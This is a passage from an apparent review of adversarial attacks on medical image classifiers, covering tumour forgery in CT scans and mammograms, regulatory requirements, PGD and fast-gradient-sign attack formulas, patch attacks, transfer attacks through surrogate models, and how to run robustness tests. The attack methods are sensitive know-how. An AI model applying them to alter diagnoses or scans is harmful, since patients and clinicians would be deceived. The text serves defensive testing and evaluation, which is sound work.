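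The Florida dermatologist committed the fraud without deceiving any software. An attacker who controls the images could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, and one who controls the record could change the code in it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue more generally in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers use the easiest method that works, and that few of them have a reason to limit themselves to invisible changes.

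Finlayson and colleagues explain why a fraudster might alter a patient's image rather than swap in someone else's. Retinal images, X-rays and photographs of skin can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch repeated swapping by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or by searching for matching images under other names. A slightly altered image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient.

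This answers only part of the objection. The check works only if the insurer runs it and has earlier images of the patient. A dishonest dermatologist could also photograph a different mole on the same person, or draw on the skin with surgical ink, which Winkler and colleagues found raises a classifier's melanoma scores. An insurer that runs the classifier itself could raise the threshold instead of altering images. Invisible alterations are worth making only where software decides the payment, someone verifies whose image it is, and a human may look at the image later.

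Drug trials come closest to meeting these conditions, but in a blinded trial the people handling the scans do not know which patients received the drug. Making every tumour look slightly smaller would improve both groups' results equally, so the attacker would also have to learn who was in which group.

The fraud argument is therefore plausible, but it depends on how the classifier is used. It applies when the classifier's output releases a payment or decides a trial, and much less when a hospital has trained the classifier on a few thousand of its own images to help its doctors set priorities. In the hospital's case, a reviewer should worry more about a disgruntled employee, a compromised supplier or an outsider who wants to harm a particular patient.

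### Adding and removing tumours

The attacks in Finlayson's paper deceive software. If a doctor also reads the scan, an attacker may instead add or remove signs of disease in the image to mislead both the doctor and the software. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. They suggest an attacker might use it to stop a political candidate, sabotage research, commit insurance fraud or even kill someone.

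The software relies on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the fakes are convincing. *CT-GAN* uses one such system to add tumours and another to remove them. Each replaces a small cube of the scan with new tissue that fits the surroundings and leaves the rest unchanged.

Three radiologists first read a set of scans without knowing that the researchers had altered most of them. The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the forgeries in 20 more scans. The researchers also ran the altered scans through a program for detecting lung cancer.

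| Reader | Added tumours accepted as real | Removed tumours missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, not warned | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, warned | 60% | 87% |
| Detection program | 100% | 100% |

The warning helped much more with added tumours than with removed ones, probably because a removed tumour leaves nothing suspicious to inspect. The figures for warned radiologists are rough because they come from only three readers and 20 scans. In practice, a radiologist might also have the patient's earlier scans, and a large tumour that vanished between visits would attract attention. However, image generators have improved a great deal since 2019.

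Zhou, Zuley and colleagues did a similar study with mammograms, published in *Nature Communications* in 2021 as *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a generative network to change the parts of a mammogram that matter for diagnosis, making healthy breasts look cancerous and vice versa. The altered images reversed the classifier's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally diagnosed correctly. Five breast radiologists were asked to pick out the altered images and found between 29% and 71% of them.

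The classifier did better than the lung program, since almost a third of the forgeries failed to change its answer. The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because the studies used different organs, generators and classifiers. The wide range among the radiologists is more informative, because it means a hospital could not rely on whichever radiologist was on duty to notice a forgery.

A forged tumour also differs from an adversarial example in that the classifier reads the scan correctly. If a scan shows a realistic tumour, "cancer" is the right reading, but the scan no longer matches the patient's body. Training the classifier to be more robust would not help, and a more accurate classifier might be fooled more reliably. The remedy is to stop people altering scans, or to make alterations detectable by signing each image when the scanner produces it.

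Mirsky's team also tested whether an outsider could get a hospital's scans. With the hospital's permission, they gained access to the network beside the CT scanner and intercepted scans, which the hospital did not encrypt on its internal network. The test covered one hospital in one year, so it shows that such access was possible but not how common it is.

### What attackers are known to have done

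There appears to be no published, confirmed case of anyone deceiving a diagnostic classifier in clinical use, whether by altering images, poisoning its training data or forging a tumour. The evidence for these attacks comes from experiments.

Statements by people in the field are consistent with this, but none settles it. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that "no published data exists" on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Chen was talking about departments rather than classifiers. Chen also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is difficult to establish without data. In *10x Coffee Talk*, a discussion at the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, participants disagreed about whether anyone had seen a real attack on a device's AI, and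 some thought the concern was exaggerated.

Ordinary cybercrime against hospitals is well documented. *Healthcare in Europe* cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025. Healthcare providers in the European Union had at least 289 security incidents in 2024, and ransomware caused an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care.

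Ransomware attacks and data breaches matter to a threat model because they show that outsiders regularly reach hospital networks, but they should not be reported as attacks on AI. Ransomware locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, so a classifier may stop working but does not start giving false diagnoses. In a data breach, someone copies information without changing it, though a thief who copies an image archive also acquires the material to train a surrogate model.

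The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A successful alteration would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and the hospital could prove otherwise only if it had kept the original image. Large-scale fraud would be harder to hide because it leaves a pattern in the payments. The record so far suggests that criminals who get into a hospital's network find ransom more profitable than false diagnoses, so a reviewer should rank ransom as the greater threat.

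### Which rules are binding

Manufacturers and hospitals face a mixture of law and advice. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding, but manufacturers may depart from FDA guidance. The EU regulates medical AI through its AI Act and its older medical device law. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM have jointly issued recommendations, called a practice parameter, for hospitals that use imaging AI.

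| Document | Binding? | What it asks about attacks | Does it demand adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Yes, for makers of connected devices | Reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and a plan for handling weaknesses | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | No | Secure design, with documents to show it | No |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | No, and not final | An account of how the maker addresses AI-specific risks | No |
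| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality | Not by name |
| ACR-SIIM practice parameter, 2026 | No | Encryption, restricted access, logs and local testing | No |

### The United States

Section 524B covers "cyber devices", which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Many AI-enabled devices qualify. Makers of cyber devices must have processes that give a reasonable assurance of security, and must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale. These duties are general enough to cover an attack on a classifier, but a manufacturer could meet them with good passwords, encryption and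 prompt updates alone.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version, explains how the agency would like manufacturers to meet the law. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* notes that the guidance lists controls for manufacturers to assess but does not mandate specific technical measures.

The separate draft on AI-enabled devices is more specific. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks that the makers of cyber devices should address when they apply to sell one:

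- data poisoning
- model inversion and model theft, in which an attacker infers details of a model or makes a copy of it
- model evasion, which covers adversarial examples
- data leakage
- overfitting
- model bias
- performance drift, a change in accuracy over time

"Data leakage" here means the exposure of private data, not the testing error described earlier. Several of the other listed problems usually happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* gives the example of someone who biases a model by manipulating its training data.

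A manufacturer could respond to the evasion item by attacking its own classifier and reporting the results. It could also argue that nobody can alter images on their way to the classifier. According to Innolitics, the draft suggests penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed data to see whether it crashes. Both are useful, but a classifier can pass both tests and still misread a slightly altered X-ray. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* also directs manufacturers to a standard from AAMI, an American standards body, on the security of machine-learning devices.

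The guidance has been in draft since January 2025, and the final version will still be nonbinding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

The duties in section 524B apply when a company asks the FDA for permission to market a device. A hospital that trains a classifier on its own images and never sells it might not submit an application, so the classifiers most likely to be trained on small datasets may also be the ones no regulator has examined for security.

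### The European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A developer who downloads public weights for transfer learning therefore has to consider whether someone tampered with them.

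Most diagnostic classifiers sold in the EU will count as high-risk under the AI Act, because EU law requires an independent body to assess them as medical devices. Article 15 of the Act was due to apply to them from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). For uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, the new date is 2 December 2027.

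Article 15 does not prescribe a test, but a manufacturer would struggle to prove that its measures against adversarial examples are effective without testing them on such examples. In practice, the article may therefore come close to requiring adversarial testing. Much depends on how assessors interpret "where appropriate" and on the technical standards that will accompany the Act. Until August 2028, manufacturers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires them to consider information security when they develop software but does not specifically address attacks on machine learning.

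### Recommendations for hospitals

The governing council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* at its 2026 annual meeting, according to the ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). The parameter describes its contents as neither inflexible rules nor a legal standard of care.

The document recommends that hospitals encrypt data in storage and in transit, limit access to approved users and devices, and keep records of the data that AI tools read. Users should log in with a second proof of identity where feasible. Encryption in transit would have hindered the interception in Mirsky's hospital test. Hospitals should also keep an inventory of their AI models and their versions, and local experts should test models on the hospital's own data against targets set in advance. The document advises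 additional oversight for models that the FDA does not regulate, including those a hospital developed itself. It does not mention testing with deliberately altered images.

An earlier white paper from the two organisations, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole department. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* highlights its advice on layered safeguards, regular drills and staff training, since most successful attacks exploit human behaviour. This advice fits the record of real incidents better than a focus on adversarial examples would.

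In December 2026 the ACR announced an accreditation programme for facilities that use imaging AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess security, privacy, local testing and continuous monitoring (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). For now, a hospital that wants a classifier tested against attack will have to require the test in the purchase contract or arrange it itself. The threat model specifies which images the testers may alter, by how much, and what they may know about the classifier.

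## Testing against altered images when the attacker has the model

The most demanding test is a white-box attack, in which the tester uses the classifier's weights to work out how to alter an image slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The test imitates an attacker who has the weights, such as a supplier's employee or a server administrator, or anyone if the developer has published them. Researchers have cut the accuracy of ordinary medical classifiers from about 90% to zero with changes too faint to notice.

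### Why tiny changes work

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained the effect with a linear classifier, the simplest kind. It multiplies each pixel's intensity by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a score above zero means "diseased".

Take a grey image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by at most epsilon = 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. To raise the score, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the score, but together they add

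50,176 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 10

Random noise of the same size also moves every pixel up or down by 0.02, but about half of these changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The typical change in the score is

√50,176 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04

Many classifiers convert a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A healthy image with a score of −5 gets a 0.7% probability of disease. The aligned change raises this to 99.3%, while random noise leaves it at about 0.7%. A person would see the same faint grain in both altered images.

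For a linear classifier, the smallest epsilon that can change the answer is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 5 / 502, or about 0.01. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the formula for a change twice as large, which flips the score's sign and keeps its magnitude the same.

### How far this explains deep networks

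Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not linear overall, is close to linear around any one image, because developers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. An attacker could then treat the network as a linear classifier and calculate its weights near that image. An attack based on this assumption fooled many kinds of network, which supported their argument. When they moved an image further in the same direction, the networks kept misclassifying it, so the errors were not isolated. They acknowledged that linearity did not explain every mistake.

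*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the basic assumption of the linear explanation. A typical network is made of many linear pieces, and the study calculated where each piece begins and ends on the line from an image to its altered version. The network switched pieces more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The paper concludes that the assumption is false. The results do rule out a network that is strictly linear over the whole distance. However, the output of a network with many short linear pieces can still rise steadily along that line, which is enough for the attack to work, so the linear example is best treated as a good first approximation.

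It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. A newer explanation, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), is that medical images contain many faint patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a small change can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them. On five public medical collections, networks that relied on such patterns had a balanced accuracy of 0% under a strong attack with an epsilon of 4/255.

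### The two gradient attacks

Training changes the weights to reduce the network's error, measured by a number called the loss. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓL(x, y) for an image x with correct diagnosis y, gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Standard machine-learning software can calculate it in a fraction of a second.

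The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves by exactly epsilon (ε) in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so one large step can fail to find the most harmful image within that limit.

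Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

Here α is the step size. If a step takes a pixel more than epsilon from its original value, Π moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500 and epsilon is 0.02, Π changes a value of 0.521 to 0.520. The attack usually starts from a random point within the permitted range, and a tester can repeat it from several such points.

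PGD is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) looked for more damaging changes by restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of several images of digits and everyday objects. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that other attacks using only gradients would seldom do much better. Researchers still treat PGD as the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

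### Three medical classifiers reduced to zero

Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The first screened retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, the second screened chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third screened close-up photographs of skin for melanoma. They then attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.02.

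They also tested patches, which are small, conspicuous pictures that an attacker places on an image. To make one, the computer adjusts the patch p to maximise

the average of log P(target diagnosis | image with p added)

over many training images, positions, rotations and sizes. The same patch then works on images the attacker has never seen. As a control, the researchers made patches from ordinary medical images, choosing those that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target diagnosis. They pasted these in at the same scale.

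The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

| Test images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing. It means that the attack reversed every correct answer, and the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. The researchers judged the PGD changes to be invisible but did not test this with a panel of doctors.

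Accuracy understates the harm done by the control patches. On the chest X-rays, they reduced accuracy by less than three points but reduced the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance. Accuracy probably held up because most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung. Some of the harm also reflects reasonable behaviour by the classifier, since a photograph with a piece of melanoma pasted into it does contain melanoma. The adversarial patches were still far more damaging, so covering part of the image cannot explain their effect.

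A radiologist would notice a patch, so patches are useful only against systems where nobody looks at the image. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could stick one on a camera lens to affect every photograph. They added patches digitally in their experiment, however, and a physical patch on a lens might be too blurred to work.

None of the three datasets was small. The retinal collection has more than 80,000 photographs. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) followed the same process to collect their data and trained on 75,397 retinal photographs, 53,219 chest X-rays and 18,438 skin photographs.

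There is little reason to expect a classifier trained on fewer images to resist these attacks better, because the attacker needs only the model's weights and the original image. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested four compact networks trained on limited medical data, and all four performed much worse under both gradient attacks, a one-step attack and projected gradient descent (PGD). The network with the best average performance under the one-step attack came second under PGD, so the ranking of networks can depend on the attack.

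### Why medical images seemed easier to attack

Ma and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *Pattern Recognition*, tested how small a change to an image could be and still fool the classifier. They also used ResNet-50, and varied epsilon from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The table gives accuracy at an epsilon of 1/255.

| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
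| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| One step | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The one-step attack, which relies on the linear approximation, was almost enough on two of the datasets but left 30% accuracy on the third. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which is designed to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one, worked about as well as PGD.

The chest X-ray result is less impressive than it looks because the classifier was poor at detecting collapsed lungs even in unaltered images, with an AUC of only 0.61 despite its 94% accuracy.

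Ma and colleagues trained further networks on X-rays with a third and a fourth label (masses and nodules), attacked them with an epsilon of 0.3/255, and found that more classes made the attack easier.

| Attack | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| One step | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, and a classifier with more classes has more possible wrong answers. A four-class classifier like Kermany's may therefore be easier to fool than one that only separates healthy from ill.

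Ma and colleagues' comparison of medical images with photographs of everyday objects exaggerates how much more vulnerable the medical images are. They report that photographs often need an epsilon above 8/255, but that figure comes from another paper, in which the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label. This is harder than producing just any wrong label.

They offer two explanations. The first is that some medical images have intricate textures, and maps of the network's sensitivity show larger sensitive areas in these images than in photographs. They consider this only a partial answer, since photographs can be intricate too. Their main explanation is that ResNet-50 is too large for these tasks. When they plotted the loss around example images, it stayed fairly flat for photographs but rose steeply for medical images, as they would expect from an overly complex network on a simple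 task.

If that is right, developers with small datasets have reason to worry, because they often fine-tune the same large networks on far fewer images. But plots of a few images are weak evidence, and a better test would compare networks of several sizes on the same medical images. Choosing a smaller network might not solve the problem, because Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained to resist attacks needs more capacity than one trained only for accuracy.

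### Faults in chest X-ray studies

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 published studies, including those of Finlayson and Ma. Each based its conclusions on a single dataset, and nine tested only one network design. Nine considered only two classes, although one X-ray can show several diseases. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them with few steps and small values of epsilon.

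The team then attacked networks that score 18 findings, using PGD with 25 steps and an epsilon of 1/255. They measured what share of an image's k most probable true labels were among the network's top k. On X-rays from the NIH collection, a network trained on that collection scored 13.8% for k = 1, and one trained on CheXpert scored 1.6%. For k = 3, a network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, scored highest at 34.9%, and the NIH network scored 21.4%. Which of two designs, DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, scored higher also depended on the dataset.

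Ghamizi and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that some networks are fairly resistant and that earlier reports of 100% attack success are far from true. With k = 1, accuracy under attack rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as they increased epsilon. A larger epsilon permits every change that a smaller one does, so a good attack can never do worse with it. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few. They also give no scores on unaltered images for the same measure, so a low score could come from a poor network instead of the attack.

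A second attack pushed the network toward diseases that rarely occur with the one it had predicted. It lowered the NIH network's result from 13.8% to 2.7%, which confirms that the first attack was too weak. The study is therefore good evidence that results depend on the dataset, the measure and the attack, but it does little to show that any of the networks is safe.

It also points out that confusing two diseases that need the same treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different treatments, but a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

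### A malaria classifier that only seemed to resist

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) shows how easily a weak test can mislead. Hasan and colleagues tested networks that detect malaria parasites in microscope images of blood cells, using 27,558 images, half of them showing infected cells. To fit one network, Swin-Tiny, on a portable device, they stored its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, a technique called quantization. This cut its size from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its accuracy at about 98%.

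Running PGD for 20 steps with an epsilon of 0.03 reduced the accuracy of the quantized network to 0%, and did the same to a second, much smaller network, MobileNetV3. The researchers had suspected that rounding the numbers would protect the network. The earlier one-step attack seemed to confirm this, because the quantized network kept 68% accuracy and the original only 15%.

Hasan and colleagues blame gradient masking, in which damaging changes still exist but the gradient does not lead the attacker to them. Rounding can cause this because it produces a function with flat steps, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. However, their published algorithm calculates the gradients on the original network, which does not round. The one-step images may have worked less well because they were made for a slightly different network. In either case, anyone who had stopped after the one-step attack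 would have reported a protection that did not exist.

The researchers split the images at random, so leakage may have inflated the 98%, but it cannot explain a fall to zero.

### Running the test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists mistakes that led researchers to believe in defences that did not work. Much of its advice also applies to ordinary classifiers. The table adapts this advice into settings a reviewer can use and lists signs that the attack itself is faulty.

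| Part of the test | Reasonable setting | Sign of a faulty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | PGD from ten random starts, plus an attack of a different design | The one-step attack does better than PGD |
| Epsilon | Several values, from 0.5/255 up to one that brings accuracy to zero | Accuracy rises as epsilon grows |
| Number of steps | 100, then doubled until no more images change diagnosis | Accuracy is still falling at the last doubling |
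| Noise control | Random changes of the same epsilon to every pixel | Noise fools images that PGD did not |

The second attack should differ substantially from PGD. Many papers also run the basic iterative method, but it is almost the same as PGD, only without the random start. A reviewer should count the classifier as fooled on an image if any of the attacks succeeds, because a real attacker needs only one that works.

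If random noise lowers accuracy nearly as much as PGD does, the classifier is fragile even without an attacker, and a slightly noisier scanner could cause errors. Usually PGD lowers accuracy far more.

The reviewer has to state the intensity scale, because it determines how large a change a given epsilon allows. If intensities run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.02 is about five grey levels out of 255. If they run from −1 to 1, as they did after Ma's preprocessing, it is half that. Many developers also divide intensities by their standard deviation, often about 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 0.03 is then less than two grey levels, compared with nearly eight on the scale from 0 to 1. Converting every epsilon to grey levels of the original image makes the values comparable.

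The alterations should also survive being saved to a file. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so rounding would erase a change of 0.3/255. Ma's results at that size therefore apply only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network. If the threat model includes an attacker who alters files in the archive, the tester should save each altered image in the hospital's format, reload it and apply the usual resizing before judging whether the attack succeeded.

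The attack should target the clinical decision that the classifier informs. With Kermany's classifier, an attack that turns one urgent diagnosis into another counts as a success in the four-way test but doesn't change the referral. The tester should try to push the combined probability of the urgent diagnoses across the referral threshold.

The reviewer should report results for ill and healthy patients in separate rows. Suppose that under attack a classifier still flags 50 of 500 urgent scans and clears 450 of 500 non-urgent ones. Its accuracy is 50%, which hides that its sensitivity has fallen to 10%. Separate rows also matter because an attacker may want only to hide disease in ill patients, or only to justify unnecessary operations on healthy ones. If the classifier covers several diseases, the reviewer should list which diagnosis the attack changed each one to.

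A hundred images of each kind are enough to show that an undefended classifier fails under attack. If it classifies none of 100 attacked images correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 0% to about 4%. Attacking 100 images with ten starts of 1,000 steps each takes a million gradient calculations, which a modern graphics processor can finish in hours.

### What the result proves

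A successful attack proves that changes of the stated size can make the classifier fail on those images, which anyone can confirm by running the altered images through it. The attack does not show that an attacker could obtain the weights or get an altered image into the hospital's system. Those questions are part of the threat model.

Failure under such an attack also does not show that the classifier is unreliable in ordinary use. Hasan's quantized network kept 98.2% accuracy on badly blurred images, although PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Blur and sensor noise are very unlikely to line up with a network's weights by chance. For the same reason, the random noise in the linear example moved the score by only 0.04.

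A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a better attack might succeed. Carlini and colleagues note that other researchers quickly refuted most published defences, often with attacks that already existed. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, but each proof covers only one image, and most methods need a network designed for the purpose. The proofs also cover only small changes to each pixel, so they offer no protection against a patch, a forged tumour or another patient's scan.

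The test also does little to distinguish ordinary products. Nearly every classifier trained only for accuracy scores close to zero under a competent white-box attack, so a buyer comparing scores of 0% and 2% learns almost nothing about which classifier is safer. The test is most informative when a developer claims that a classifier resists attack. Without that claim, a reviewer can reasonably assume the classifier would fail and spend the time finding out who can alter the images.

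## Testing against attackers who lack the model or the medical images

A white-box attack needs the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have. They can instead train a surrogate model, alter images until the surrogate misclassifies them, and submit those images to the target classifier. Transferability is the degree to which images that fool one model also fool another. Most developers with a small dataset start from public weights, and transferability can be high when the attacker starts from the same weights.

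### Why two models can make the same mistakes

The linear classifier in the previous section had 50,176 weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knew them could raise the score by about 10 by changing each pixel by 0.02. An attacker with a surrogate knows only the signs of the surrogate's weights. Each change raises the target's score where the two models' signs agree and lowers it where they differ. If a is the share of weights whose signs agree, the score rises by about

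10 × (2a − 1)

For unrelated models, about half of the signs agree (a ≈ 0.5) and the changes cancel out. If 80% agree, the score rises by 6, which takes a healthy image from −5 to 1 and raises its predicted probability of disease from 0.7% to 73%. A surrogate can therefore be useful to an attacker even if it is a fairly poor copy.

Deep networks that start from the same ImageNet weights differ at first only in the last layer, and Raghu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes large networks rather little. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, suggest two reasons why such networks would make similar errors: they start from the same weights, and they keep some of the features they learned from photographs. The second reason could also apply to networks with different architectures, which cannot share starting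 weights but may have learned from the same photographs.

### Targets trained on a few thousand images

Bortsova and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays, and patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, some of which contained breast cancer that had spread. They split each collection by patient and set aside a test set. They trained the small targets on about 3,900 eye images, 4,000 chest images and 14,900 lymph node images, and the surrogates on about ten times as many, none of which they had used to train the targets.

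Each network was an Inception-v3 or a DenseNet-121 and started from either ImageNet or random weights. The attacker could not submit trial images to the target. The researchers ran the one-step attack and PGD with an epsilon of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels. The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. In each row, the surrogate started the same way as the target.

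| Images | Starting weights | No attack | Surrogate with the same architecture | Surrogate with the other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Eye | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lymph node | ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Pretraining made the eye classifier useful but also easy to attack. The pretrained classifier's AUC on the altered photographs was 0.13, which means that it scored healthy eyes higher than diseased eyes in 87% of pairs. The attack hardly changed the performance of the eye classifier trained from scratch, but that classifier was barely useful even on untouched images, where its AUC was 0.61.

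The trade-off was much milder for the other images. Pretraining raised the AUC of the chest classifier by 0.05, and the attack then lowered it by at most 0.11. For lymph nodes, pretraining slightly lowered the AUC. A developer could therefore leave it out without harm, but would gain little because the attack was weak with or without pretraining.

The researchers altered every test image, from both ill and healthy patients, before calculating the AUC. A real attacker may alter a single image, and the AUC does not measure how many patients would have crossed the referral threshold. The damage came from the direction of the changes, not from noise in general. In a separate test on larger classifiers, the researchers shuffled the same changes at random across the pixels, and the AUC fell by no more than 0.01.

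The targets trained from scratch on small datasets were attacked only with surrogates also trained from scratch, but an attacker might use a pretrained surrogate instead. Bortsova and colleagues tested that combination with larger training sets and a shared architecture. On all three kinds of image, the pretrained surrogate worked less well than one trained from scratch, so the omission probably matters little.

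### How much separate data and a different architecture protect

To separate the effects of data and architecture, the researchers trained larger target models from random weights on half of each collection. They trained the surrogate models on either the same half or the other half.

| Surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same images, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
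| Other images, same architecture | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same images, other architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other images, other architecture | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Training the surrogate and the target on separate images weakened the attack, even though both sets came from the same collection. An attacker's images would usually come from another hospital, which might weaken the attack further, but this experiment did not test that. Halving the number of training images for the eye-image surrogate also weakened the attack, raising the target's AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75.

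The benefit of combining the two kinds of protection varied by image type. For eye images, different data raised the AUC by 0.12, a different architecture raised it by 0.11, and both together raised it by 0.22. For chest X-rays, a different architecture raised it by 0.16, and changing the data as well added only 0.01.

Pretraining can matter more than all of these factors. When the target and surrogate both started from ImageNet weights and learned from the same eye images, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 with the same architecture and to 0.24 with different ones. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better when pretraining improves accuracy more. Their results mostly fit this rule but cover only three kinds of image. The small lymph node targets are an exception, since pretraining made them slightly less accurate and slightly easier to attack. The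 rule is a reasonable guess for a new kind of image, but a reviewer should still test it.

### Finding out which pretrained network a classifier came from

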